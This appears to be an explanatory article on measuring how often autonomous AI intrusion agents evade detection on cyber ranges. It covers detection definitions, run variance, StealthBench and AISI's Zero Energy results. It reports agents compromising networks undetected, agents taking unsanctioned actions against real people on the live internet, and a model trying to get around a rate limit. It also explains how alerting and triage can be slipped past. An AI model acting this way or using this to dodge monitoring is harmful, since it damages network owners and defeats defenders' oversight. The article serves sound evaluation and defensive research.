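# How much an AI intrusion agent's stealth varies between runs, and how many runs it takes to measure it

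## Why one run does not show how stealthy an agent is

An AI intrusion agent is a language model that uses software tools to try, on its own, to break into a computer network and move through it. Government institutes, security firms and independent researchers test these agents on practice networks to learn how far they get, and in some of these tests they also record whether the defenders notice. An agent's stealth is how well it escapes notice. One run is a poor guide to stealth because an agent that slips past the defenders once may set off their alarms the next time, even if the model, task and network are unchanged. A stealth score is an estimate of the probability that the agent escapes notice, so measuring it takes repeated runs.

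### One run from first command to verdict

A language model only produces text. The software around it, called the scaffold, turns that text into action and contains the prompts, tools, memory handling, time limits and retry rules. Erdem (2026), in *How Reliable Are AI Attackers Against a Fixed Vulnerable Target?*, describes a simple scaffold. On each turn, the model returns some reasoning, one command and a label for the current phase of the attack. The scaffold runs the command, feeds the output back to the model and prompts it for the next command. It stops any command that takes longer than 300 seconds, intervenes when the model repeats itself, and ends the attempt after 25 turns. Erdem treats these rules as properties of the test harness, not the model. The same model may behave quite differently under different rules.

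A run is one complete attempt by the agent at one scenario, starting from a reset state. A scenario is a target network or task with a fixed goal. The target is often a cyber range, a simulated network for attack and defence exercises.

*Synthetic APTs* (Balassone, Mayoral-Vilches et al., 2026) reports 20 runs on two cyber ranges, with an AI defender active in every run. The intrusion agents were instructed to imitate five advanced persistent threats (APTs), which are well-resourced and often state-backed hacking groups. In one run, an agent driven by Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 imitated North Korea's Lazarus Group and attacked a simulated technology company with about 20 machines. Half an hour before the attack began, a defender using the same model started hardening the network from the company's monitoring server, where it could also read and respond to alerts and logs. The intruder then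 received an entry point and a set of objectives, and both agents worked for the next five and a half hours. Within 84 minutes, the intruder had taken over eight machines and the company's central account system. The defender never detected the intrusion, according to a timeline that a language model compiled from both agents' logs and a human supervisor checked against the raw records.

The verdict on a run comes from the detection stack: the sensors, the rules that raise alerts, the triage of those alerts, and the people or AI systems that decide whether something is wrong. A common component is endpoint detection and response (EDR), software on each machine that records activity, raises alerts and may block actions. *Detecting Offensive Cyber Agents*, from the think tank IAPS, proposes additions including decoy systems that attract autonomous attackers and AI that sorts the growing volume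 of alerts.

How stealthy an agent appears depends as much on the monitoring system as on the agent. In *Finding Cloud Misconfigurations with Frontier AI*, a case study by the UK government's AI Security Institute, engineers ran agents against a staging copy of the institute's own research platform. A basic commercial alerting system flagged none of the autonomous agent activity as a security event, so anyone using only that system would have judged the agents stealthy. A more advanced monitoring system, with a sensor on the hosts, identified some of the aggressive behaviour as anomalous.

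A run cannot show how stealthy an agent is if nobody is watching for it. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that two OpenAI models broke into a hardened range in every completed run. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) notes that the range had automated endpoint protection but no security operations centre, the team that watches alerts and responds to them. Peter Haigh of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre therefore said in Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities* that the results give no evidence that a model could evade a capable team of that kind.

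### The number behind the verdicts

Without graded scores, a run has two possible outcomes: the stack detects the agent or it does not. In the simplest useful model, each run is like the toss of a weighted coin, with probability p of detection. If one could repeat the run endlessly, p would be the share of runs with a detection. The detection rate in the actual runs is an estimate of p.

A single run can only put that estimate at 0 or 1. For an agent with p = 0.5, either value is off by 0.5, the largest error possible for that p.

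A few more runs help less than one might hope. If the runs are independent, the chance that all n go undetected is (1 − p)^n. For three runs at p = 0.5, that is 0.5³ = 0.125, or 12.5%. So an agent that defenders catch half the time still goes undetected throughout one three-run test in eight, on average. If eight teams each ran such a test, on average one of them could truthfully report that the agent was "never detected in three runs". If only that team published, readers would not see the detections in the other teams' tests.

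The same sum for other values of p:

| Chance of detection in one run (p) | Chance that one run goes undetected | Chance that three runs all go undetected |
|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 90% | 72.9% |
| 0.25 | 75% | 42.2% |
| 0.50 | 50% | 12.5% |
| 0.75 | 25% | 1.6% |
| 0.90 | 10% | 0.1% |

Three clean runs are not worthless, then. They make it hard to believe that the stack catches the agent nine times in ten. They are also about six times as likely at p = 0.10 as at p = 0.50 (0.729 / 0.125), which is some reason to lean towards the stealthier reading. What they cannot do is separate an agent that gets caught once in ten runs from one that gets caught once in four, since a clean record of three is common in both cases. For someone who has to decide how much to rely on an alarm, that is a large difference. (The 12.5%, by the way, is the chance of three clean runs if p is 0.5. It is not the chance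 that p is 0.5, which would also depend on how plausible that value was beforehand.)

Erdem's study suggests that real agents are no more regular than coins, at least in whether their attacks succeed. It did not measure detection. Erdem gave each of four models 100 runs at the same deliberately vulnerable target, with the same prompt and scaffold. The models broke into all three of the target's services in 61, 25, 85 and 56 runs. Three runs picked at random from the model with 56 successes would all have the same result, whether success or failure, about a quarter of the time. A tester who saw only those three matching runs would think the model was consistent. According to a survey Erdem cites, earlier studies typically report between one and ten runs per model.

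### What has to stay the same

The coin model has a single p only if every run uses the same procedure and no run affects the next. The procedure includes the model version and its sampling settings, the scaffold, the starting state of the network, the time and computing budget, the detection stack and its defenders, and the definition of detection. If any of these changes, p may change too.

Runs with the same setup can still differ because chance affects them in three ways. The model picks its words partly at random, and one different command early on can change the rest of the run. The scaffold can magnify small differences, because a time limit or retry rule may take effect in one run but not in another. The environment also varies through network delays, background activity and, in a dynamic range as *Dynamic Cyber Ranges* (2026) defines it, other AI agents that change the network during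 the run.

A tester may also add randomness on purpose. *A Cyber Range Evaluation of Inductive Autonomous Network Incident Response Agents* (2026) reports 134 episodes, roughly 30 for each type of defender, and one of its variations is to remove randomly chosen machines from the network before an episode starts. If the rule for removing machines stays the same, p still exists, but it is an average over several networks and may not describe any of them well. The paper also reports episodes with and without simulated users. That is a deliberate change of conditions, so each setting needs its own p.

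Conditions also change unintentionally. Erdem meant to run all four models at a temperature of 0.3 (temperature controls how random the choice of words is), but his requests to Anthropic's model omitted the setting, so it ran at the default of 1.0. The provider's servers were also overloaded during the batch, which cut short 39 of that model's 100 runs. For one of the three services, its success rate dropped from 84% in the first 50 runs to 54% in the last 50, so the 69% average describes neither half of the batch. An attack tool also saved results from the first run against each machine, and 398 of the 400 runs reused them. Erdem estimates that this only shortened one step by a few seconds. Reuse could matter more in a test of stealth, because traffic that the agent no longer needs to send cannot trigger an alert.

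The opposite mistake is to attribute a difference between runs to changed conditions when it may only be luck. Balassone and colleagues made one run for each combination of hacking group, range and defender. On the company network, the defender using Claude Opus 4.6 detected the agent playing the Chinese group APT41 after about 21 minutes, while a defender using a smaller model never detected it. Opus 4.6 may well be the better defender, but one run with each model is not enough to rule out luck.

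Ten runs a side do not always settle the matter either. In AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*, the Anthropic model of that name completed a simulated attack on a corporate network in 3 of 10 attempts. A newer checkpoint, that is, a later saved version of the same model, managed it in 6 of 10, as the institute reports in AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*. The success rate doubled. Yet if one deals nine successes at random over two batches of ten runs, a split at least as uneven as three and six comes up about 37% of the time. What makes a real improvement more believable is a separate result: the newer checkpoint also completed a second range, in 3 of 10 attempts, that the earlier one had failed to complete. (These ranges had no active defenders and no penalty for setting off alerts, so none of these figures says anything about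 stealth.)

### Who needs the number, and for what

Evaluators who judge risk want to know what an agent could do for someone who keeps trying, so a rare outcome can matter more to them than the usual one. In July 2026, AISI found that agents in one of its own evaluations had acted against real people and organisations on the live internet. These unsanctioned actions occurred in 10 of 122 runs, so anyone who looked at one run picked at random would have had a 92% chance of seeing nothing wrong. The runs pool several models, so 10 in 122 is not the rate for any single agent. If an agent has a 50% chance of going unnoticed on each attempt (p = 0.5), the chance that at least one of three attempts goes unnoticed is 87.5%, provided a failed attempt does not make the defenders more watchful. That figure describes the best of three attempts, which is a different quantity from the agent's typical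 stealth.

A defender may instead use the agent to test a monitoring system. The defender then needs the p for their own network, and using a value from someone else's is risky. Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues (2026), in *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices*, call for evaluations with active defenders and warn that the results will depend on how skilled those defenders are. *ARENA* (2026) starts from a further weakness of AI defenders, which is that one that has learned to read records in one format can miss the identical attack in another. Defenders also need to know whether the alarm came in time. The fastest detection that Balassone and colleagues recorded came after about 8 minutes, and the intruder still went on to take over every machine on the network.

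Comparing two models means comparing two rates, each with its own error, and the difference can be small. In *StealthBench* (Dawson and Wood, 2026), the top two models were 1.3 percentage points apart. A comparison also requires testing both agents against the same defensive stack and recording what each achieved. In one run by Balassone and colleagues, on a military network, the agent made more than 80,000 password guesses and compromised no machines, and the smaller defender model did not detect it. On detection rate alone, that run scores the same as the one in which the Lazarus imitator took over the company. A fairer comparison counts undetected successes, the runs in which an agent reaches its goal without being detected.

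## Deciding what counts as detection in a run

To count undetected successes, a tester has to define success and detection before the first run. Success is usually easier to define, since the agent either obtains a particular file or password or it doesn't. But a detection stack reacts to an intrusion in stages, from a sensor's first alert to a defender cutting a machine off the network, and in many runs the reaction stops partway.

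### From the first alert to a response

Under the loosest definition, an attack is detected if at least one alert involves it. *Dynamic Reasoning in Next-Gen Detection and Response* (2026), a study of detection software on simulated streams of events, uses this rule. A program can apply it without human judgement, and it is strict on the agent because a single slip is enough to count as detection.

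The alert has to concern the attack, though. Monitoring software also raises alerts about harmless activity, and a tester who counts those will record nearly every long run as detected. Suppose a stack raises ten false alerts a day at random times. (One of the same paper's measures is the share of attacks that a detector finds before its false alerts exceed ten a day.) A six-hour run then contains 2.5 false alerts on average, and the chance that it contains at least one is 1 − e^(−2.5), or about 92%, even if the agent does nothing. So the tester needs a rule that links alerts to the agent's machines, accounts and hours of activity, and a few runs without an agent to see how often that rule counts a false alert.

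A stricter definition counts a run as detected only if it triggers an alert at or above a stated severity. Security products typically grade their alerts, and an overworked team may never open the lowest-grade ones. A test that counts those alerts as detections will understate what an intruder could get away with. Each vendor sets its own grades, so a published score should name the product, its rule set and the severity threshold.

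An alert then has to get through triage. *From Investigation Failures to Reliable SOC Agents* (2026) evaluates the triage decision with ALERT-BENCH, which gives an AI system alerts from both attacks and harmless activity. The system searches the records surrounding each alert for evidence, then dismisses or escalates the alert. If triage dismisses an alert about a real intrusion, the organisation misses the agent even though its sensors detected it.

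Defenders may still misunderstand an intrusion after escalating it, so a tester can also require a correct account of what happened. *GenAI-Driven Threat Detection with Microsoft Security Copilot* (2026) describes a Microsoft AI agent that writes such accounts. It looks for activity that earlier alerts missed and describes the attack, including the users or machines involved. To judge whether an account is correct, a tester needs a record of the intrusion, which the intrusion agent's command log can supply, and a rule for how much the account must get right. The rule might require defenders to name every machine the intrusion agent controlled, or just the point of entry, and some runs will count as detected only under the more lenient rule.

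The strictest definition counts a run as detected only if the defender stops the attack. *PocketAgents* (2026) tested AI defenders against an emulated attack on a small company network, with a network block as the only countermeasure under test. The defenders blocked the attack in 13 of 18 trials. In those 13, the attack got no further than the first machine and no files left the network. The other five count as undetected under this definition, even if the defender noticed something.

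One run can get different verdicts under these definitions. Take an invented run that starts at 09:00:

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 09:20 | A sensor raises a low-severity alert about the agent's login |
| 10:40 | A sensor raises a high-severity alert about a server the agent is using |
| 11:05 | An analyst puts both alerts down to maintenance and dismisses them |
| 13:00 | The agent reaches its goal |
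| 10:00 the next day | Another analyst goes through the logs and reconstructs the intrusion correctly |

If any alert counts, the stack detected the agent after 20 minutes. If only high-severity alerts count, it took 100 minutes. If the alert has to survive triage, nobody detected the agent while it was working. A correct account of the attack came 21 hours after the agent reached its goal, so whether the run counts as detected under this last definition depends on whether the test was still collecting evidence the next morning. No response stopped the attack. Two teams could apply their definitions correctly and still disagree on whether this run was a detection or an undetected success.

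Testers can avoid most of this trouble by logging when a run passes each stage and choosing the headline definition before seeing any results. Readers with a different purpose can then work out their own figure from the log. For claims about evading defenders, escalation is probably the most sensible headline definition, since it is the earliest stage at which anyone decides that something is wrong. For claims about harm, detection should mean a response in time to keep the agent from its goal. Automatic blocks by EDR software need a separate entry in the log, because the software can stop an attack that no person or triage system looked at.

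### Verdicts, alert counts and times

A yes/no verdict is easy to explain and analyse, but it scores an agent that trips an alarm in the fifth minute the same as one that trips it in the last minute.

The number of alerts is often no finer a measure of stealth than whether the run was detected at all. An agent that guesses passwords can set off one rule thousands of times, and the log may show thousands of alerts or one, depending on how the product groups repeats. Counts also grow with the length of the run. Statistics about alerts are also easy to mistake for statistics about runs. *Dynamic Reasoning in Next-Gen Detection and Response* warns that a precision of 0.97, meaning that 97% of alerts concern an attack, does not mean that the defenders handle 97% of attacks. If one noisy run out of ten produces 97 correct alerts, the other nine produce none, and the detection stack adds three false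 ones, precision is 97% but the detection rate is 10%.

Time to detection preserves information that the verdict loses, but published times start from different moments. *Dynamic Reasoning in Next-Gen Detection and Response* measures from the attack's first event to the first alert, including the delay while records travel to the detector and wait in its queue. The defenders in *PocketAgents* blocked the attack between 26 and 76 seconds after the first prompt to the defender's model. That prompt came only after evidence of the attack had triggered the defender, so the figure excludes the time the attack had already been running. Microsoft's agent takes a median of 28 minutes per incident, which is the length of its investigation and excludes any time the intrusion had been running beforehand. Comparing these times requires the raw timestamps.

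### Runs that end before anyone notices

If a run ends after six hours and nobody has noticed the agent, the tester knows only that detection would have taken longer than six hours. Statisticians call such an observation censored. Leaving censored runs out of an average can make the less stealthy agent look stealthier. Suppose the defenders catch agent A in nine of ten runs, after two hours on average, and agent B in one of ten runs, after one hour. An average over only the runs with a detection makes A look stealthier, even though B went undetected in nine of its ten runs.

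The reason a run ended also matters. A server failure unrelated to the agent's behaviour only cuts the observation short, and so does a time limit that is the same for every run. With a time limit, the test gives no information about the hours after it.

If a run ends because the agent reaches its goal or uses up its budget of turns or tokens (the small pieces of text that a model reads and writes), that ending is a competing event. It rules out detection in that run, whereas a server failure only hides whether detection would have come. The timing of these endings is also related to stealth, because it depends on how the agent behaves. Agents that succeed early may be unusually quiet or unusually reckless, and an agent that scans everything in sight may spend all its turns in the first hour, just before the defenders would have noticed it.

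A survival curve can handle both problems. It shows the estimated share of runs that have not yet ended on their own at each point in time. The next table calculates this share for ten invented runs with an eight-hour limit, in a test that also stops a run when the agent is detected.

| Hour | What happens | Runs in progress just before | Estimated share still in progress | What this adds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
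| 1 | One detection | 10 | 100% | 10% to detection |
| 2 | Two undetected successes | 9 | 90% | 20% to success |
| 3 | One detection | 7 | 70% | 10% to detection |
| 3.5 | One server failure | 6 | 60% | Nothing |
| 4 | One token budget runs out | 5 | 60% | 12% to exhausted budget |
| 5 | One detection | 4 | 48% | 12% to detection |
| 6 | One undetected success | 3 | 36% | 12% to success |
| 8 | Time limit for the last two runs | 2 | 24% | Nothing |

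Each entry in the last column is the share still in progress multiplied by the fraction of current runs that ended that way. At hour 5, for example, it is 48% × 1/4 = 12%. The estimated chance of detection by time t, which statisticians call the cumulative incidence, is the sum of S(tᵢ) × dᵢ/nᵢ over all detection times tᵢ up to t. Here S(tᵢ) is the share still in progress just before tᵢ, dᵢ is the number of detections at that moment, and nᵢ is the number of runs in progress.

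Each run has a weight of 10% until the server fails. The interrupted run counts as undetected for the three and a half hours it lasted. The five runs still in progress then share its weight equally, so each has a weight of 12% from that point on. The weighted totals are 32% for detection, 32% for undetected success, 12% for an exhausted budget and 24% for runs still going at the limit.

A common shortcut is to treat success and exhausted budgets as censoring as well, and to apply the standard Kaplan–Meier formula to detection alone. The chance of escaping detection is then 9/10 × 6/7 × 3/4 = 0.579, so the chance of detection appears to be 42% instead of 32%. The higher figure estimates how often the defenders would catch the agent by hour 8 if nothing else could end a run and if agents that had already succeeded were as easy to catch as those still working. That estimate might be useful to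 somebody worried about intruders who stay in a network for months. But we can't use these runs to check whether agents are as easy to catch after success, because nobody was watching by then. It is better to leave the sensors and the defenders in place for a fixed period after success and to record any late detection separately.

### Counting success and detection together

When detection does not stop the run, every run falls into one of four cells:

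| | Detected | Not detected |
|---|---|---|
| Agent reaches its goal | Noisy success | Undetected success |
| Agent does not reach its goal | Noisy failure | Quiet failure |

A report should give the counts of quiet successes, noisy successes, quiet failures and noisy failures, because an agent can have a low detection rate just by failing quietly. If the test stops when the agent is detected, its design may rule out noisy successes, and some of the noisy failures would have become successes had the run continued.

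If stealth is measured over the top row alone, as the share of successes that went undetected, the denominator depends on where each agent succeeds, so an agent can score better by failing where stealth is difficult. Suppose agents A and B each make ten runs at an easy scenario and ten at a hard one. On the easy scenario, both succeed every time, and the defenders catch each of them once. On the hard scenario, A never succeeds, while B succeeds eight times, four of them undetected. Over successful runs, A scores 9/10 = 90% and B scores 13/18 = 72%, although B did at least as well as A on both scenarios. Over all runs, the undetected success rate is 9/20 = 45% for A and 13/20 = 65% for B.

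The choice of denominator can change how a study's results look, as *AgentShield* (2026) shows in a different setting. Attackers try to hijack somebody else's AI agent, and the defences include decoy tools meant to expose the hijacked agent. The test used 48 attacks designed to evade the traps, on four models, in three languages, with three repeats, for a total of 1,728 runs, or 432 per model. On Llama 3.3, 17 attacks succeeded and five of those evaded detection, which is 29.4% of successes but 1.2% of runs. GPT-5-mini refused every attack, so it has no rate over successes. The paper reports no evasions in 1,728 attempts for the two commercial models, but by its own design they account for only 864 of those runs. The defence caught all 43 attacks that succeeded on those models, which is a good record but one based on far fewer cases than 1,728.

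### StealthBench

Dawson and Wood built StealthBench to score success and stealth together. They verified by hand 11 incidents in which security-testing agents on real bug-bounty programmes (schemes that pay outsiders for reporting flaws) found a vulnerability but handled it carelessly, and made 14 tasks from them. Each task is a small web application with a hidden string for the agent to recover, and each has a careful solution and a reckless one. In one task, the agent can prove that it has too much access either by creating a disposable test account or by altering existing accounts. The prompt does not mention stealth, so the scores measure how the models behave when they haven't been asked to be stealthy.

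Eight models attempted the tasks, with a limit of 50 turns. Dawson and Wood planned five runs per model and task, or 560 in all, and reruns to replace provider failures brought the total to 771 usable runs. They removed a run if the test software crashed, but counted it as a failure if the agent reached the turn limit without the string. They also excluded runs in which the agent never issued a command. Claude Opus 5 refused the prompt every time, so it has no score. The benchmark therefore covers only models that agree to take part. That is a reasonable choice, but estimating how likely a given model is to carry out an attack would require counting refusals.

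Three language models (GPT-5.6 Sol, GLM 5.2 and Kimi K3) judge each run by reading its complete record together with a list of what counts as a stealth failure in that task. No detection software monitors the runs. Each judge returns a pass or fail and a score from 0 to 1, and the majority decides. The list covers up to six kinds of lapse: leaking passwords and keys, making destructive changes, setting off monitoring systems, leaving identifying marks in the target's logs, mixing private notes into reports, and making needless requests.

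This gives three metrics. The safe success rate is the share of valid runs in which the agent solves the task and passes the panel. The reckless solve rate is the share of valid runs in which it solves the task but fails the panel. Stealth@Solve is the panel's mean score over solved runs. The counts in the following table are calculated from the published percentages.

| Model | Valid runs | Solved, passed | Solved, failed | Not solved | Safe success rate | Stealth@Solve |
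|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 117 | 63 | 32 | 22 | 53.8% | 0.656 |
| Kimi K3 | 99 | 52 | 39 | 8 | 52.5% | 0.578 |
| GLM 5.2 | 119 | 60 | 43 | 16 | 50.4% | 0.558 |
| Qwen 3.7 Plus | 112 | 46 | 27 | 39 | 41.1% | 0.611 |
| Nemotron 3 Ultra | 70 | 28 | 5 | 37 | 40.0% | 0.822 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 70 | 25 | 16 | 29 | 35.7% | 0.601 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 69 | 24 | 20 | 25 | 34.8% | 0.540 |
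| Trinity Large Thinking | 115 | 40 | 7 | 68 | 34.8% | 0.843 |
| All models | 771 | 338 | 189 | 244 | 43.8% | not given |

Trinity has the highest Stealth@Solve of the eight models but ties for the lowest safe success rate. Its safe successes came mostly from easy tasks, with 33 of the 40 on the four tasks where the models as a group did best. Trinity ran each of those tasks ten times and succeeded safely in 33 of the 40 runs, while Opus 4.8 did so in all 40. Opus has the lower Stealth@Solve because it solved far more tasks overall and the panel faulted a third of its solutions. On one task, the models succeeded in 70.4% of runs, and the panel failed every one of those successes. A model too weak to solve that task avoids having those failures counted in its Stealth@Solve, but its safe success rate is no higher as a result. Dawson and Wood are right to make the safe success rate their primary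 metric.

Their table combines noisy and quiet failures into a single column of unsolved runs. The panel gave a full set of verdicts on 770 of those 771 runs, so the data that Dawson and Wood released should be enough to separate the two kinds of failure. This would show whether Trinity's 68 failures were quiet or noisy.

The panel's judges agree well with each other. They were unanimous on 87.9% of runs and split two to one on the other 12.1%. Fleiss' kappa, a measure of agreement among several judges in which 0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is perfect, was 0.834. On average, any two judges agreed on about 92% of runs, and the published kappa implies that they would have agreed on about 51.5% by chance, given how often they passed and failed runs. But Dawson and Wood acknowledge that agreement shows consistency and not accuracy, and they collected no human verdicts to compare with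 the panel's. All three judges are also among the eight models under test, although the paper's list of limitations gives the number as two. The judges don't see which model produced a run, which rules out open favouritism, but they could still make the same mistakes.

A larger limitation is that the panel rates tradecraft, meaning how carefully the agent worked, and careful work can still set off an alarm. The disposable test account in the example above passes, but creating an account leaves a record that might well trigger a monitoring rule. Conversely, an agent that mixes its private notes into a report fails, even if no sensor on the target network detects it. The safe success rate is therefore neither an upper nor a lower limit on the rate of undetected success against a real security stack. Dawson and Wood list a comparison with EDR software as future work. Without that comparison,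 53.8% is only the rate at which the best model solved a task in a way that at least two of three language models judged discreet.

### Zero Energy

AISI's Zero Energy range is nearly the opposite case, with real protective software on the machines but no published verdict on detection. AISI's earlier ranges had neither defenders nor defensive tools, according to its *Frontier AI Trends Report*. Zero Energy simulates a company that does sensitive commercial research. Its network has separate corporate, management and research sections and a dedicated workstation for administrators, according to Help Net Security. The agent has to recover the stored password hash (a scrambled form of the password) of the research section's administrator. It starts without login credentials, and AISI did not plant a route for it to find.

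Mathur reports in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* that GPT-6.2 Astra reached the goal in all 12 of its runs and GPT-6 Astra in all 11 that it completed. An unrelated infrastructure fault cut short a twelfth GPT-6 Astra run. The older GPT-5.6 Sol failed in every run. Leaving the interrupted run out of the success rate is defensible, but a measurement of detection would still include it as a censored run, along with the number of hours it lasted.

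These 23 completed successes belong in the top row of the four-cell table, but we can't tell which column, because the endpoint protection may have logged a great deal or nothing. Help Net Security, Mathur and Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* give run counts, durations and costs but no alert counts. The test had no response team, so we can conclude only that the automated protection did not stop the two models on its own.

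Even a full alert log from these runs would need careful interpretation. A misconfigured router let the models reach internal systems without first breaking into the outward-facing machines, so the log would miss any alarms a real entry might have caused. AISI plans to test starting positions outside and inside the network in the next version. The range also had no real users. On a live network, alerts about an intruder arrive among alerts about employees, and whoever triages them has to tell them apart.

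A run's duration also matters, because it determines how long a security team would have had to notice the intrusion. GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes, according to Engadget, and its median was 15.4 hours, against 42.6 hours for GPT-6 Astra. AISI wrote, in a passage that Mathur quotes, that a real attacker would have to "avoid or outpace any detection or security team". Suppose a team had a constant 5% chance of catching either model in each hour. A 5.3-hour run would then have a 76% chance of going undetected (0.95^5.3), a 15.4-hour run 45%, and a 42.6-hour run 11%. The two models would be equally stealthy per hour, but at their median durations, a GPT-6.2 Astra run would be about four times as likely to go undetected as a GPT-6 Astra run.

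## Variation that comes from the agent and its scaffold

GPT-6.2 Astra's runs on Zero Energy varied widely in length, even though the network and the goal were the same. Such differences can start within the agent, from the words the model generates and the scaffold's rules.

### How a model picks its next command

A language model writes one token at a time. At each step, it computes a score for every token in its vocabulary. Software converts the scores into probabilities and draws one token at random according to those probabilities. The software adds that token to the input and the process repeats, so a 30-token command takes 30 random draws.

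The temperature, T, sets how strongly the draw favours the likeliest tokens. If token i has the score zᵢ, its probability is e^(zᵢ/T) divided by the sum of e^(zⱼ/T) over all tokens j. A low T pushes the probabilities further apart. In this invented example, the next token decides which of three commands the agent starts to write:

| Command | Probability at T = 1 | At T = 0.3 | At T = 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
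| Scan the network | 60% | 90.8% | 100% |
| Read a local file | 30% | 9.0% | 0% |
| Log in to a server | 10% | 0.2% | 0% |

Even at a temperature of 0.3, the agent starts with something other than the scan in about one run in eleven. If a run contained 20 choices with these odds, the agent would pick the most likely option every time in only about one run in seven (0.9076^20 = 0.144).

The same temperature can mean different things at different providers. As Erdem points out, Anthropic's scale runs from 0 to 1 and OpenAI's from 0 to 2, and each provider samples in its own way. A report that gives a temperature should therefore also name the provider and the exact model version. Dawson and Wood left every agent in StealthBench at its provider's default, which is a reasonable way to measure models as people normally use them, but the default may differ between models.

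### Why temperature 0 does not make runs identical

According to Anthropic's documentation, which Erdem quotes, results "will not be fully deterministic" even at temperature 0. At that setting the software always takes the most probable token, so one would expect the same input to produce the same output.

Computers round numbers to a limited number of digits, so the order in which they add them can change the total. Suppose a machine keeps three digits and has to add 100, 0.4 and 0.4. If it starts with 100 and adds each 0.4 separately, it rounds 100.4 down to 100 both times and ends with 100. If it adds the two small numbers first, it gets 100.8, which it rounds to 101. A language model's scores for possible next tokens come from a huge number of such sums. The differences are tiny, but they can change which token scores highest when two are almost tied.

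The order of the additions changes from one request to the next mainly because server load varies, according to *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, a post from the AI company Thinking Machines Lab quoted by Willison (2025). The post argues that the main cause is not the unpredictable order in which a processor's cores finish their work, which was a popular explanation, because the calculation usually contains no step that depends on which core finishes first. A server processes requests from several users together in a batch, and the size of the batch depends on how busy the server is. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) explains that batch size affects how the processor splits long sums into blocks, and so affects the order of the additions. An agent's next command can therefore depend on how many other people are using the same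 service.

Thinking Machines Lab also published replacement routines that do the sums the same way whatever the batch size. LMSYS built on them to offer deterministic output in SGLang, its software for running models. A tester who hosts an open-weight model can use such software, but one who rents a model through a commercial service usually can't control how the provider does its arithmetic.

Two intrusion runs can differ even if the model's arithmetic is identical, because the model's input includes the output of its tools. That output contains timestamps, process IDs and results that arrive in varying order. A difference of one character gives the model a different input, and the runs can diverge from there.

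Perfect repeatability is undesirable when measuring stealth, because ten identical runs all follow the same path and so give no more information than one. Deterministic software is useful for finding out why a particular run went wrong. To estimate a detection rate, the tester should let the runs vary, using the sampling settings that the conclusion is meant to cover.

### From one early choice to a different attack

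Erdem's target had a web application, a remote login service and a file server that held a file of passwords. After scouting the target, GPT-4o-mini turned to the file server first in 82 of its 100 runs, and qwen2.5-coder did so in 63. GPT-4o-mini found the passwords and tried them on the login service in 49 runs, and qwen did so in 57, without being told to in the prompt. Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite usually began with the web application. They reached the login service before they had read any passwords, so they guessed, and never tried a password from the file. These two approaches would leave quite different records on the login service.

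Erdem labelled each turn of a run with its phase (scouting, attacking one of the three services, or exploring after a break-in) and counted how many different phase sequences each model produced in 100 runs.

| Model | Temperature | Mean turns per run | Distinct sequences in 100 runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 0.3 | 16.15 | 48 |
| qwen2.5-coder:14b | 0.3 | 11.84 | 69 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.3 | 24.01 | 98 |
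| Claude Sonnet 4 | 1.0 | 11.35 | 28 |

GPT-4o-mini rarely followed the same sequence twice. Each of its 56 fully successful runs followed a different one, though these runs look the same in a table of results.

These counts probably exaggerate how different the attacks were. Two runs that differ only by one extra turn of scouting count as two sequences, and a long run has more room to differ than a short one. Length doesn't explain all of the variation, though, because qwen's runs were shorter than Gemini's and still more varied. Claude's count is hard to compare with the rest because Claude ran at a higher temperature, which adds variety, while a service outage reduced variety by cutting 32 of its runs down to a few almost identical turns.

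Erdem also measured at which turn the runs diverge. At turn 4, GPT-4o-mini's commands were about as varied as a choice among seven equally likely commands (an entropy of 2.75 bits, and 2^2.75 = 6.7). By turn 6, they were as varied as a choice among 24. Claude ran at the highest temperature of the four, but its successful runs were nearly identical for the first nine turns and then spread out sharply at turn 13. That fits the formula for sampling, since even a high temperature adds little variety where the model is almost certain of the next token.

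Erdem's data show that the same agent can take many routes through the same target, but not whether its detection rate varies with the route, because nothing was monitoring for intrusions.

### From different attacks to different verdicts

A simple calculation connects the route to the verdict. Suppose an agent takes m actions that the defenders could notice, and they notice each one with chance d. If the actions are independent, the same reasoning as for repeated runs gives a chance of (1 − d)^m that they miss all m, so

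chance of detection = 1 − (1 − d)^m.

With d = 0.05, the results are:

| Visible actions in the run (m) | Chance of detection |
|---|---|
| 5 | 23% |
| 10 | 40% |
| 20 | 64% |
| 40 | 87% |

An agent that happens to find a short route in one run and a long one in the next can thus go from a 23% chance of detection to a 64% chance, without being less careful in any single action. If half of its runs take 5 visible actions and half take 20, its detection rate is the average of the two chances, or 43%. Averaging the numbers of actions first, and putting the result of 12.5 into the formula, gives 47%, which is too high.

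The coin model still holds despite this variation, as long as the agent picks its route afresh in each run under the same conditions. In that case, its p is 43%. The command logs help to explain why only some runs end in detection.

Actions also differ in how visible they are. If action i has a chance dᵢ of being detected, the chance that none is detected is the product of all the (1 − dᵢ). Nineteen actions with a 1% chance each lead to detection 17% of the time. Adding one action with a 90% chance raises that to 92%. In a case like this, the number of actions hardly matters, and the detection rate depends on how often the agent's early choices lead it to the one highly visible action.

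Independence is the weakest assumption in the calculation. If the detection stack has no rule for a technique, the twentieth use is as invisible as the first. Other rules count events and raise an alert only after, for example, a set number of failed logins. Defenders who have noticed something odd may watch later actions more closely, which raises d during the run. The agent may also react to the defences. In one StealthBench run that Dawson and Wood examined, GPT-5.6 Sol hit a rate limit and tried to get around it, which added more visible actions after the first sign of trouble.

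Without independence, we know only that the chance of detection lies between d and m × d, capped at 100%. For 20 actions at d = 0.05, the range is 5% to 100%. The formula therefore helps explain why routes matter, but a tester should estimate the detection rate from the verdicts on whole runs. An action also has no exact definition, so a scan of a thousand machines might count as one action or as a thousand.

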